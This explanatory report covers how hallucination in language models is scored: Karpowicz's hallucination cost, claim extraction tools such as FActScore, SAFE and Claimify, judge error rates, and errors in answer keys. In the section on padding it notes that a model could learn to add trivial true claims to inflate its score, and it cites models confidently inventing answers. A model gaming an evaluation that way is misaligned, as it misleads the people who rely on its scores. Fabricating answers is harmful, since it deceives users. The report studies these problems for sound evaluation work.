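# Hallucination cost in language models: scoring fabricated and missing facts against a ground truth

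## What the hallucination cost measures

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents with confidence. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which word comes next; assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on such models. The name is a loose metaphor, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the error differs fundamentally from hallucination in human perception. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three popular models for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a different title, and none had the title or the year right.

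The same group gives a second case in a later *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, "What does PGGB stand for?" One model answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another gave the name of an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the models abstained by saying "I don't know" or asking for more context.

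Hallucination arises partly in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate the statistics of its text. Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not met. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that the rate of hallucination after pretraining is at least roughly the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at that stage, even if the text contains no errors. Models seldom get country capitals wrong, because these appear many times in the text. Later stages of training reduce hallucination but do not eliminate it. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives 54, on a scale from −100 to +100, as the leading score on a test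 by the firm Artificial Analysis that tracks both recall of facts and hallucination.

### From a verdict to a number

Researchers commonly judge each response as either containing a hallucination or not. In both of their papers, Kalai's group counts a text as an error if it contains at least one plausible falsehood. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) review how the term has changed and also reach a yes-or-no definition, in which an output contains a hallucination if and only if at least one of its claims is false according to the body of knowledge the evaluator has chosen as the reference.

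One of their examples is a model's summary of a news item about a company called TechCorp. In the news item, quarterly revenue was $2.1 billion against an expected $2.3 billion, the chief executive blamed supply chains for the shortfall, and the shares fell 8%. In the summary, the revenue is right, but TechCorp beat expectations and the chief executive praised the company's performance. Because those two claims are false, the summary counts as a hallucination, as it would with one false claim or twenty. The verdict doesn't take into account that the summary leaves out the fall in the share price, though an investor might care about that more than anything else in the article.

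A hallucination cost scores a reply with a number instead of a verdict. The number grows with each error, and omissions count as errors too. Michał Karpowicz of the Samsung AI Center Warsaw defined it in a paper on the impossibility of hallucination control, as Definition 10 in the June 2025 version and Definition 14 in the current one. Karpowicz uses it in a theorem about properties that a language model cannot have all at once, where the best answer is the one with the lowest attainable cost. The definition doesn't depend on the theorem, and one can apply it to any question and any reply.

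It has three ingredients. Write q for the query and r for the response.

The response facts, K(r), are the set of facts that the response asserts. A fact is defined by its content, not its wording, so "the talks took place in May" and "the two sides met for their talks in May" express the same fact. Nobody has direct access to facts in this sense, so in practice evaluators work with claims, which are single checkable statements they extract from the text.

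The ground truth, T(q), is the set of relevant facts that someone has labelled as the correct answer to the query. If it included every true fact, relevant or not, every response would be missing nearly all of them. The labels have to come from outside the model, from a database or a human judge, so the cost can be no more accurate than the labels. Karpowicz acknowledges this limit, calling it naive to suppose that a model could consult an oracle with the true and relevant facts for every possible query.

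The last ingredient is the difference between the two sets. Some facts may be in the response and not in the ground truth; these are the fabricated facts. Others may be in the ground truth and not in the response; these are the missing facts. Together they form what mathematicians call the symmetric difference of the two sets, everything that belongs to exactly one of them. Facts that belong to both cost nothing. If every fact has the same weight, the hallucination cost is a plain count:

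J(r,q) = number of fabricated facts + number of missing facts

The June 2025 version uses H instead of J and leaves open which distance to use between the two sets. The current version specifies the symmetric difference and measures its size in a more general way that allows some facts to count more than others.

The birthday question is the simplest case because its ground truth contains a single fact. The right date has a hallucination cost of 0, even if the model guessed it. "I don't know" has a cost of 1, for the missing date. A wrong date has a cost of 2, because the reply includes a false date and omits the true one. Kalai and colleagues cite the same ranking from OpenAI's guidance for its models, in which a correct answer is better than no answer, which is better than a wrong one. That ranking doesn't cover partly correct replies, for which the count gives less obvious results.

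Under this definition, "fabricated" facts can include true claims that are not in the ground truth. In another example from Liu and colleagues, the question is who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The model answers Haruki Murakami and adds that his novels explore alienation and surrealism. The winner was Jon Fosse, so Liu and colleagues find one false claim in the reply and one true claim, the remark about the novels. But if the ground truth contains only the fact that Fosse won, the remark about the novels also counts as fabricated. The reply then costs 3, because it includes two facts that are not in the ground truth and omits one that is.

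The ground truth also determines whether the cost measures faithfulness (agreement with a source supplied with the query) or factual correctness (agreement with the world). *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination, gives examples in which the two differ. In one, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, a user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model replies "Paris". The cost is 2 if the ground truth is the document, but 0 if it is the world. In another, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names the Tokyo Games as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris Games have taken place. Bang and colleagues would not call this a hallucination, since the answer agrees with the training data; they class it as a failure of factuality. The hallucination cost does not exempt such answers, so the cost of the Tokyo answer is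 2 if the ground truth is up to date.

### Four replies to one question

Karpowicz's paper uses a question about the outcome of talks between two countries, A and B. This report assumes that the ground truth consists of three facts: that the talks took place, that A sought a trade agreement, and what the actual outcome was. It also assumes that the model has only the first two facts available. The scores below are calculated for this report from the definition, with each fact counting as one, and do not come from the paper.

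| Reply | Fabricated | Missing | Cost J | Any false claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full abstention: "I don't know" | 0 | 3 | 3 | No |
| The two known facts and an invented outcome | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| The two known facts and an admission that the outcome is unknown | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| A disclaimer about everything: the talks, A's aims and the outcome | 0 | 3 | 3 | No |

These scores depend on how one reads the replies. Full abstention is easy to read because the reply asserts nothing about the talks, so K(r) is empty and all three facts are missing. The second reply replaces the actual outcome with an invented one. This substitution counts as one fabricated fact and one missing fact.

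The third reply scores 1 if "the outcome is unknown" means only that the model can't tell the user the outcome, since it then adds no fact about the talks. If the sentence means that nobody knows how the talks ended, and an outcome is on record, the reply contains a fabricated fact and scores 2, the same as the invention. The fourth reply is also ambiguous. It scores 3 if the disclaimer means that the model cannot confirm that any talks took place, what A wanted or how things ended. A bare "I don't know" gets the same score, so the longer, more careful wording makes no difference. If the disclaimer means that the talks didn't happen, it is a fabricated fact and the score rises to 4.

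The third reply is the best of the four because it states what the model knows and adds nothing else. Most people would want this behaviour, which is a reason to count both fabricated and missing facts. A yes-or-no verdict on whether a reply contains a false claim cannot distinguish this reply from the two that tell the user nothing, since none of the three contains one.

The comparison between the second reply and the first is less comfortable. **The invented answer beats full abstention**, 2 to 3, although it is the only one of the four that would mislead the user about the very thing the user asked. The reason is simple arithmetic. Let the ground truth contain n facts, and let a reply contain a correct facts and b fabricated ones. It is then missing n − a facts, so

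J = n − a + b

Full abstention has a hallucination cost of n, so a reply has a lower cost than abstention whenever it contains more correct facts than fabricated ones. The reply here contains two correct facts and one fabricated fact, so its cost is 2, compared with 3 for abstention. The fabricated fact still raises the cost, which would be 1 without it. A reply containing only the fabricated outcome would have a cost of 4.

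The count penalises the made-up outcome, but true background facts can offset the penalty. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the reply is for. Most readers would prefer a long briefing with one wrong detail among many sound ones to no briefing at all, but someone about to sign a contract based on the outcome would prefer no answer. To suit the second reader, a scorer could raise the penalty for fabrication. With missing facts still at 1 each, the invented answer scores worse than full abstention once the penalty for a fabricated fact exceeds 2.

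The result also depends on the assumption that the ground truth contains three facts. Read literally, the question asks only for the outcome. If the ground truth contained only the outcome, full abstention would cost 1. The two background facts would count as fabricated because they would lie outside the ground truth, so the third reply would cost 3 and the invented answer 4. Full abstention would then have the lowest cost, even though the third reply tells the user everything the model knows.

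## Turning a response into facts and checking them

Scoring a language model's response requires turning its sentences into K(r), the set of response facts. The definition of the hallucination cost does not specify how to do this. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) counts atomic facts, relational structures and transformation rules as elements of knowledge, so a "fact" can be large or small. Liu and colleagues treat claim extraction as a design decision that whoever builds the evaluation must make and disclose.

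Evaluators use roughly the same procedure, and each step can change the hallucination cost. They split the response into claims, reword each claim so that it makes sense on its own, remove claims that can't be checked, and merge duplicates. Then they judge whether a reference supports each remaining claim, contradicts it, or does neither.

### One sentence, two ways to split it

Suppose a user asks how the February 2025 talks between countries A and B turned out, and the reply contains this sentence: "After tense talks that month, the two signed a trade agreement that cuts tariffs by 15%."

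The evaluator is usually another language model with written instructions and a few worked examples. It removes "tense", which is an opinion. It replaces "that month" with February 2025 and "the two" with countries A and B, because a search for "the two signed a trade agreement" could return an agreement between any two countries. Then it splits the sentence. It might produce two claims:

- A and B held talks in February 2025.
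- A and B signed a trade agreement that cuts tariffs by 15%.

Or it might produce five:

- A and B held talks.
- The talks took place in February 2025.
- A and B signed an agreement after the talks.
- The agreement concerns trade.
- The agreement cuts tariffs by 15%.

If the reply later repeats that the countries signed a trade agreement, the evaluator counts that fact only once, because it treats the facts as a set. It then compares the claims with the ground truth, which it has to split into equally small facts. The table gives the cost of the sentence in two situations and the cost of answering "I don't know".

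| What really happened | Two claims | Five claims |
|---|---|---|
| The talks ended without an agreement | Reply 2, "I don't know" 2 | Reply 4, "I don't know" 3 |
| A and B signed a trade agreement that cuts tariffs by 10% | Reply 2, "I don't know" 2 | Reply 2, "I don't know" 5 |

With the two-claim split, inventing an agreement and getting a percentage wrong give the same hallucination cost, and either reply does no better than silence. With the five-claim split, the invented agreement gives a cost of 4, because three claims depend on it and the real outcome is missing. The wrong percentage still gives a cost of 2, but that reply now does much better than "I don't know". Most readers would probably prefer the finer split here, since inventing an agreement is a bigger error than getting a tariff cut wrong by five points. However, the finer split counts that single invention three times.

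A mismatch between the two splits is worse. If the evaluator splits the reply into five claims but leaves the ground truth as two facts, and then looks for identical facts, nothing matches. In the 10% case, the hallucination cost would be 7. Practical checkers avoid this by testing whether the ground truth supports each claim, since a larger fact can support a smaller one.

In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) show why a response cannot simply be split into claims until nothing is left to split. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides naturally into a claim about each state, but one can also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Their criteria for a good claim do not include how finely the response is split, and they cite earlier studies in which finer splitting did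 not consistently improve fact-checking.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) popularized the procedure in *FActScore*, where they asked three systems to write biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Annotators broke the texts into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% mixed supported with unsupported facts, so a single verdict per sentence would have obscured which facts were supported. Other annotators looked up each fact in the English Wikipedia. On the tenth of the data that two people labelled, they agreed in 96% of cases for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI, which writes from search results.

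A FActScore is the share of a response's facts that the reference supports. The three systems, all now long outdated, scored 42.5%, 58.3% and 71.5%. The score doesn't account for missing facts. It also relies on the assumptions that nobody could dispute whether the reference supports a fact, that all facts matter equally and that the reference doesn't contradict or repeat itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions.

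The biographies raised the same problem as the invented agreement, because some facts depended on an earlier fact that was unsupported. Annotators labelled these dependent facts "irrelevant" without looking them up. The published scores still include them in the denominator, so they lower a system's score as much as unsupported facts do. A hallucination cost that left them out would be 2 for the invented agreement in the five-claim split, compared with 4 under the plain count.

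SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. A language model extracts the claims, rewrites vague references and decides whether each claim is relevant enough to check. For each relevant claim, it runs five searches, reading the top three results from each and refining the query as it goes. It then decides whether the results support the claim.

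Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that both methods try to check everything. SAFE extracted claims such as "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV" from ordinary text. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the time, place and other details needed to identify it. Its extractor receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can resolve pronouns straight away. Three annotators compared the two methods' claims on 120 texts and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAFE, because Song and colleagues left out its relevance check to save time and money, and that step might have removed some of what the annotators disliked.

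Later researchers have mostly refined these methods. *VeriFastScore* (2025) speeds up VeriScore, which needed about two hours to check 10,000 claims. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, keeps the original's two steps and three assumptions. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as a main measure, but runs it with GPT-5 instead of the GPT-4 that Song and colleagues used.

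### How good are the extracted claims?

Metropolitansky and Larson tested the extraction step separately from the checking. Three annotators familiar with the field marked whether each of 6,490 sentences, drawn from 396 Microsoft Copilot answers, contained a factual claim. They needed practice to agree on this. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, rose from 0.44 in their first practice round to 0.72 in the final round.

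The two researchers also built their own extractor, Claimify. For each sentence, it selects the checkable part, resolves ambiguities, and then splits what is left into claims. If readers would probably disagree about what a sentence means, even with the surrounding text, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. One of their examples is "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one.

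The table below compares Claimify with VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, a method that splits and rewords sentences in a single prompt. The third column gives the share of claims that follow from the source text. The last two columns show how much checkable information the claims covered and how much uncheckable material they left out.

| Method | Claims | Follow from the text | Checkable information covered | Uncheckable material left out |
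|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

DnD produced almost four times as many claims as VeriScore. VeriScore missed 44% of the checkable information, so a hallucination cost that used it would overlook fabrications in that part of a reply and count correct facts there as missing. SAFE and DnD turned most of the uncheckable material into claims. Since no reference supports an opinion, a cost based on either extractor would penalize opinions as if they were fabrications.

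Claimify has the best balance of the four, but its developers designed the test, used a single dataset, and had GPT-4o both extract the claims and grade them. When they checked samples by hand, they disagreed with GPT-4o about whether a claim follows from the text in 5 of 80 cases, and they agreed with 97% of its coverage labels in a sample of 80 sentences.

Rewording a sentence as a claim can also remove context the claim needs. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a podcast about electric vehicles features a clash between the host's free-market views and John Smith's support for government regulations. An extractor might reduce this to "John Smith supports government regulations". The claim makes sense on its own, but a checker may find that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare and reject it, although the original sentence was true. To measure the problem, they wrote a version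 of each claim with as much context as possible, checked both versions and compared the verdicts. When they used Google Search for evidence, the missing context changed the verdict on 11.5% to 13% of claims, depending on the extractor.

### Claims that the reference does not settle

Song and colleagues asked annotators to judge 320 claims against Google results. The results supported 176 claims and contradicted 9. The other 135 were inconclusive, nearly all because the results didn't address some part of the claim. For example, the results neither supported nor contradicted the claim "Japanese people encountered tigers in the form of stuffed animals before the Meiji era." The task was clear enough that the three annotators agreed unanimously on 82% of the 50 claims they all judged.

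Song and colleagues group the 135 claims with the 9 contradicted ones as "unsupported", which gives 144 errors. Liu and colleagues would label a claim that cannot be evaluated as unknown rather than a hallucination, which leaves 9. The error count for the same claims therefore differs by a factor of 16 depending on the labelling convention.

The hallucination cost has no "unknown" category, so any response fact that isn't in the ground truth counts as fabricated. This is reasonable if the ground truth contains everything relevant to the question, but ten search results contain far less. A fact's absence is stronger evidence against it when the reference ought to mention it. PerplexityAI claimed that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934), but her Wikipedia page doesn't mention the film and the film's page doesn't mention her. Min and colleagues counted this as an error. They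 did the same with 7 of the 30 unsupported facts they examined closely, where the evidence came from reading a whole page and was often that the page didn't mention the fact.

### Hedged claims

An extractor can also introduce an error by deleting one word. Liu and colleagues insist that "X is true" and "X is likely true" be kept as separate claims, because the first is about X and the second is about the probability of X.

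Suppose the ground truth contains one fact, the outcome of the talks, and the model replies, "A and B probably signed a trade agreement." If the extractor drops "probably", the reply's hallucination cost is 0 when they signed and 2 when they didn't, the same as for a confident answer. If the extractor keeps "probably", the reply contains no definite claim to check, so its hallucination cost is 1 whether or not they signed, the same as for "I don't know".

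Keeping the hedge is more faithful to what the model wrote, but a correct hedged answer then gets no credit, and a model that put "probably" in every sentence could never be penalized for a fabrication, however misleading the result. Liu and colleagues make an exception for statements with a number, such as "X is 70% likely", which they regard as falsifiable. But a single outcome hardly tests such a statement. We would need many 70% statements to check whether about 70 in every 100 are true.

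Attributions need the same care as hedges. In 5 of the 30 PerplexityAI errors, the unsupported claim was subjective, often because the system had copied someone's opinion from Wikipedia without attributing it.

### Padding with trivial truths

SAFE's extractor also produced "3.2 is a number". It split a remark about Longwood House, Napoleon's last home, into four claims: that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world.

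Trivially true claims inflate any score based on the share of supported claims. A reply with one correct and one invented fact scores 50%, but adding eight trivial truths raises its score to 90%. The extractor may add such claims by accident, as with Longwood House, or a model could learn to write them because they raise its score.

If the ground truth T(q) is fixed and contains only the relevant facts, the eight trivial truths lie outside it and raise the hallucination cost by 8. If the evaluator instead accepts any claim that a search engine can support, and uses the number of supported claims as a, the number of correct facts in J = n − a + b, the eight trivial truths cancel out eight missing facts. The recall term in VeriScore's F1@K, which counts supported claims up to a target number, has a similar weakness.

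Evaluators have tried several remedies, including SAFE's relevance check, but Song and colleagues found that this check also removed claims worth checking. Their own rule, that a claim must describe an event or state with all the details that identify it, discourages fragments such as "Longwood House is a place". Merging exact duplicates achieves little. When Metropolitansky and Larson removed duplicates within each sentence, they lost only 452 of 73,681 claims. The Longwood House claims would remain, because they overlap but aren't exact duplicates.

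To prevent padding, a stricter evaluator could delete every claim that another claim implies, which would leave only the last of the four. But this would bring back the problem of the coarse split, because a reply that is right about the museum and wrong about its rank would lose credit for the part it got right.

### When the judge makes mistakes

For short answers, the judge can be a simple program that compares the reply with a list of accepted answers. This kind of judge, too, makes mistakes when the list omits a valid wording. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, graded answers this way and then had people audit 150 of the response units. Their main finding on the TriviaQA question set still held after the audit.

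For longer replies, the judge is usually a language model, and the direction of its errors matters as much as their number. Min and colleagues had ChatGPT check biographies it had written against Wikipedia passages. It judged 65.1% of the facts to be supported, compared with the annotators' 58.3%. A judge that combined a small LLaMA model with a second statistical test estimated 58.7%, although ChatGPT was better at judging individual facts. ChatGPT mostly erred by accepting unsupported facts, which raised its estimate, while the other judge's errors went both ways and largely cancelled out.

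*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers (misses) and rejects 10% of correct ones (false alarms). If the same rates apply to claims, then in a reply with 100 claims, 5 of them fabricated, the judge catches 3.5 of the fabrications on average but also rejects 9.5 of the 95 correct claims, so it reports 13 fabrications. For a reply with 50 fabrications among 100 claims, it reports 40. The judge makes the good reply look worse than it is and the bad one look better, which shrinks the gap between them from 45 claims to 27. The misses and false alarms balance only when 25 of the 100 claims are fabricated.

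If the evaluator calculates the number of missing facts from the number of correct ones, each false alarm raises the hallucination cost by 2, because a correct fact is counted as both fabricated and missing. The 8 surplus fabrications in the good reply would therefore raise its cost by 16.

Known error rates allow a correction, because one can solve for the true share:

true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

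This gives (0.13 − 0.10) / 0.60 = 0.05 for the good reply and (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.60 = 0.50 for the bad one, both correct. The formula holds for averages over many claims, but it doesn't identify which of the 13 rejected claims are the false alarms.

Evaluators have to estimate the judge's error rates from a sample of claims that people have labelled, and a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. If the judge rejects 10 out of 100 correct claims in the sample, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. Correcting the 13 reported fabrications would leave 11 if the true rate were 6%, but none if it were 13%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* therefore gives a confidence interval with the corrected figure.

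*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) discusses another difficulty, which arises when comparing models. A judge's error rates may differ between two models, perhaps because one writes in a more complicated style. Suppose a second model also fabricates 5 claims in 100, but the judge rejects 12% of its correct claims. The judge then reports about 15 fabrications. Correcting this count with the judge's error rates for the first model gives about 8, so the second model appears to fabricate 60% more claims than the first, although both fabricate 5. The paper advises evaluators to justify any use of shared error rates and warns that even a modest remaining bias can make the worse of two close models look better.

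### Can a detector learn from correct examples alone?

All of these methods depend on a reference or on human labels, and both are expensive. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove that in an idealised setting it is usually impossible to train a detector to find hallucinations using only correct text, even a large amount of it.

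In their setting there is a list of possible worlds, and each world determines which statements are true. The detector has unlimited computing power and is given the list, but not which world is actual. An adversary shows the detector true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repetitions, so long as every true statement eventually appears. The detector can also query whether the language model would produce a given statement. After each step it guesses whether the model hallucinates, meaning that at least one of the statements the model can produce is false. The detector succeeds if, after some finite time, its guesses are always right.

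For example, suppose the statements are "the archive contains letter 1", "the archive contains letter 2" and so on. In one possible world the letters never end, and in each of the others they stop at some number. The language model asserts every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except the one where the letters never end.

The adversary repeats the statement about letter 1 until the detector guesses that the model hallucinates. The detector has to guess this at some point, because the archive may contain only one letter. The adversary then repeats the statement about letter 2 until the detector guesses this again, and so on through all the numbers. The adversary ends up describing the endless archive, in which everything the model asserts is true, yet the detector keeps guessing "hallucinates" forever because correct examples can never show it where the true statements end.

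Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible exactly when language identification is possible. In that problem, which E. Mark Gold posed in 1967, an algorithm must work out from examples which set they come from. One half of the proof is straightforward, because if an algorithm can identify the actual world, a detector can compare the model's statements with it.

The other half assumes that a detector exists. The examples rule out every world that lacks one of them, which leaves the actual world and any larger world that contains all of its truths. Running the detector on a larger world's statements, as if they were a language model's output, rules that world out, because some of the statements are false in the actual world and the detector eventually flags them. A detector would therefore solve the identification problem, and Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that only a limited range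 of collections allows a solution.

One example in the paper appears to be mistaken. The possible worlds are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and the paper claims that no detector exists for them. But taking the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually identifies the right world, so by the paper's theorem a detector exists. This doesn't affect the theorem.

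The problem becomes easy when errors are labelled. The adversary must now show the detector every statement, true or false, with the correct label. Whenever a false statement appears, the detector checks whether the language model would produce it and reports a hallucination if so. A truthful model is never flagged, and any false statement a model can produce eventually appears and is caught. This method works for every countable list of worlds.

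Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training with human feedback. The result is less applicable to practice than that suggests, because "sooner or later" has no upper limit, the labels contain no mistakes and the language model receives no prompts. It also does not rule out the checking procedures described above. A complete ground truth labels errors automatically, because any claim outside it counts as fabricated. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it can cope with wrong labels.

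## Deciding what counts as the correct answer

After splitting a response into claims, an evaluator must compare them with the ground truth, T(q), the relevant facts labelled as a correct answer. Karpowicz leaves the labelling to "some external agency" with a database or dataset.

A cost of 0 therefore means only that the response agrees with the labeller. If the labeller enters the wrong birth year for a person, a model that gives the right year has a cost of 2, and a model that makes the same mistake as the labeller has a cost of 0.

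Karpowicz calls T(q) the best available approximation to the truth and gives fact-checked datasets, human judgements and external knowledge bases as examples. In the June 2025 version he used Gödel's theorems to explain why no model can consult an oracle for every query. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a system of axioms is consistent, strong enough for arithmetic, and can be listed by a program, it cannot prove every true statement about numbers. The current version omits this argument and is better without it, because the theorems concern what formal systems can prove. When evaluators cannot establish a birthday or the outcome of some talks, it is because nobody recorded the fact, the sources conflict, or the question has no single answer.

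Karpowicz also remarks that his impossibility result does not seem to depend on how anyone builds T(q). A measured cost certainly does.

### Where a complete answer ends

For every question, the hallucination cost counts any fact missing from the reference as false. Database researchers call this the closed-world assumption. It suits a printed railway timetable, where a train that isn't listed doesn't run, but few references are as complete.

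Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, train simple language models on facts about films. Each fact is a line with an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and a generated line counts as a hallucination if it is not on the list of true lines. Suppose the list pairs Timothée Chalamet with Zendaya in *Dune: Part Two* but not with Rebecca Ferguson, who is also in the film. A correct line pairing Chalamet with Ferguson would count as a hallucination, just like a line that wrongly names Christopher Nolan as the director.

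Open-ended questions make it harder to decide when the list of correct facts is complete. One of Karpowicz's example queries is "tell me about recent AI breakthroughs". A reply might name five real ones. If the labeller listed three breakthroughs, all of them in the reply, the cost is 2, for the two unlisted ones. If the labeller listed thirty, including all five, the cost is 25, for the ones missing from the reply. The reply is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how many breakthroughs the labeller listed.

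The current version of Karpowicz's paper formally defines a fact as relevant if a limited amount of reasoning can derive it from the query's content together with T(q). A labeller can't use this test to decide where the list T(q) should stop, because T(q) is one of the test's inputs.

Facts that follow from other facts cause a related problem. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. One question asks for the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry, which is 30 years. If a model replies that Watts was born in 1817 and Terry in 1847, the user can do the subtraction, but a literal comparison counts two fabricated facts and one missing one, for a cost of 3. Karpowicz treats two sets of facts as equivalent if unlimited reasoning leads from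 either to the same conclusions. This concept could help here, but his cost compares the sets as they stand.

An evaluator could make the comparison less strict by counting a listed fact as present if the reply implies it. The age gap would then no longer count as missing, but the two birth years would still be outside T(q) and together add 2 to the hallucination cost.

### Facts that change and facts in dispute

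T(q) depends only on the query, but the right answer often also depends on when somebody asks. A list of recent breakthroughs is out of date within months. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluations of open questions name a bounded, versioned reference, such as a Wikipedia snapshot.

A snapshot can't serve as the ground truth when the correct answer changes during the conversation. Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent (a model that acts step by step in an environment) claiming to see an object. The truth of the claim may depend on whether the agent has already picked up a lamp or opened a door. The same question then has different correct answers at different steps, so the ground truth must depend on the history as well as the query.

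The earlier example of talks between countries A and B becomes a disputed question if A announces an agreement and B denies that there is one. A labeller who trusts A will list one fact in T(q), that the two countries reached an agreement. A model that asserts this has a cost of 0. A model that reports A's announcement and B's denial has a cost of 3, because neither of its facts is on the list and the listed fact is missing. If the labeller instead lists the announcement and the denial as two facts, the model that reports both has a cost of 0 and the model that asserts an agreement has a cost of 3.

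Haas and colleagues mostly avoided disputed questions. They removed a question if its sources pointed to more than one distinct answer and they could not correct the entry. This makes the remaining answers more trustworthy, but a benchmark without disputed questions can't show how a model behaves when its sources disagree.

### False presuppositions and fiction

Some questions contain a mistake. One SimpleQA question asks who governed the Indian state of Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949, and the listed answer is Sri Prakasa. A model gave that name but added that he had served until 27 May 1950. If the model is right about the date, it has corrected the question, which most users would welcome. But if T(q) contains only the name, the correction counts as a fabricated fact and adds 1 to the hallucination cost.

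Models also flag mistakes in questions that contain none. Asked for the full name of the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán, born in 1988, a model replied that it could find no such player and suggested the name might be slightly different. The listed answer is Juan Pablo Guzmán Perdomo. A labeller who wants to reward corrections has to check which questions contain a mistake.

Liu and colleagues combine a false presupposition with fiction. In their example, a user states that Freedonia lies on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. The model has a document describing Freedonia as a fictional country with no real capital, from the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup* (1933). It still replies that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million inhabitants.

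If the labeller treats the question as a request for the name of a capital, no name is correct, so T(q) is empty. An empty reply then has a hallucination cost of 0, while the helpful reply, that Freedonia is fictional, has a cost of 1. To avoid this, the labeller has to include the correction in the ground truth, for example as the two facts that Freedonia is fictional and that it has no capital. The model's reply then has a cost of 5, because it contains three fabricated facts and omits both true ones.

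Liu and colleagues judge the two statements about Freedstadt false and the population figure unknown, since nobody knows the population of Freedonia in the film. This is a little inconsistent, because they judge the capital by the real world, where Freedonia doesn't exist, and the population by the world of the film. Judged by the real world, the population figure is false too. Even people who try to specify the reference carefully can switch between two references within one answer.

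### More than one acceptable answer

SimpleQA Verified gives the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, as 33.7738. A city is several kilometres wide, so a slightly different figure can be just as good. Haas and colleagues therefore accept anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022. The original instructions to the automatic grader had required a match to the last significant figure.

Someone has to choose how far a number can be from the key and still count as correct. According to the key, the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 200 stars an hour by 1913. A model answered that she could do three a minute, or 180 an hour. This answer is wrong with a margin of 5% and gets a penalty of 2, but with a margin of 10% it is right and gets no penalty. Three a minute may well be the same estimate in rounder form, in which case the answer doesn't contradict the key.

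The choice affects published results. When Haas and colleagues replaced single numbers with acceptable ranges, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. (The score combines the share of all questions that the model got right with the share it got right among those it attempted.)

Dates raise the same issue of precision. Some SimpleQA questions asked for only a month and year when the answer key gave a full date, and others asked for a full date when the key gave only a month and year. If an evaluator scores the day, month and year as separate facts, a model that correctly gives only the requested month and year is marked as missing the day.

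### Errors in published answer keys

Beyond these hard cases, some labels are wrong. Each SimpleQA question has at least two web references supplied by different people, but Haas and colleagues still found incorrect answers and dead or irrelevant references, including one to an NFT (a digital collectible).

They started with 4,326 questions and first thinned them out for reasons that mostly have nothing to do with correctness. They removed near-duplicates, for example, since 119 questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. This left 1,218 questions. For these they compared the key with its references and with the answers of models that could search the web. They dropped 101 questions as ambiguous or as having sources with conflicting answers, and another 44 because the numerical answers differed by more than 5%. **About 12% of the questions they examined did not survive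 the check.**

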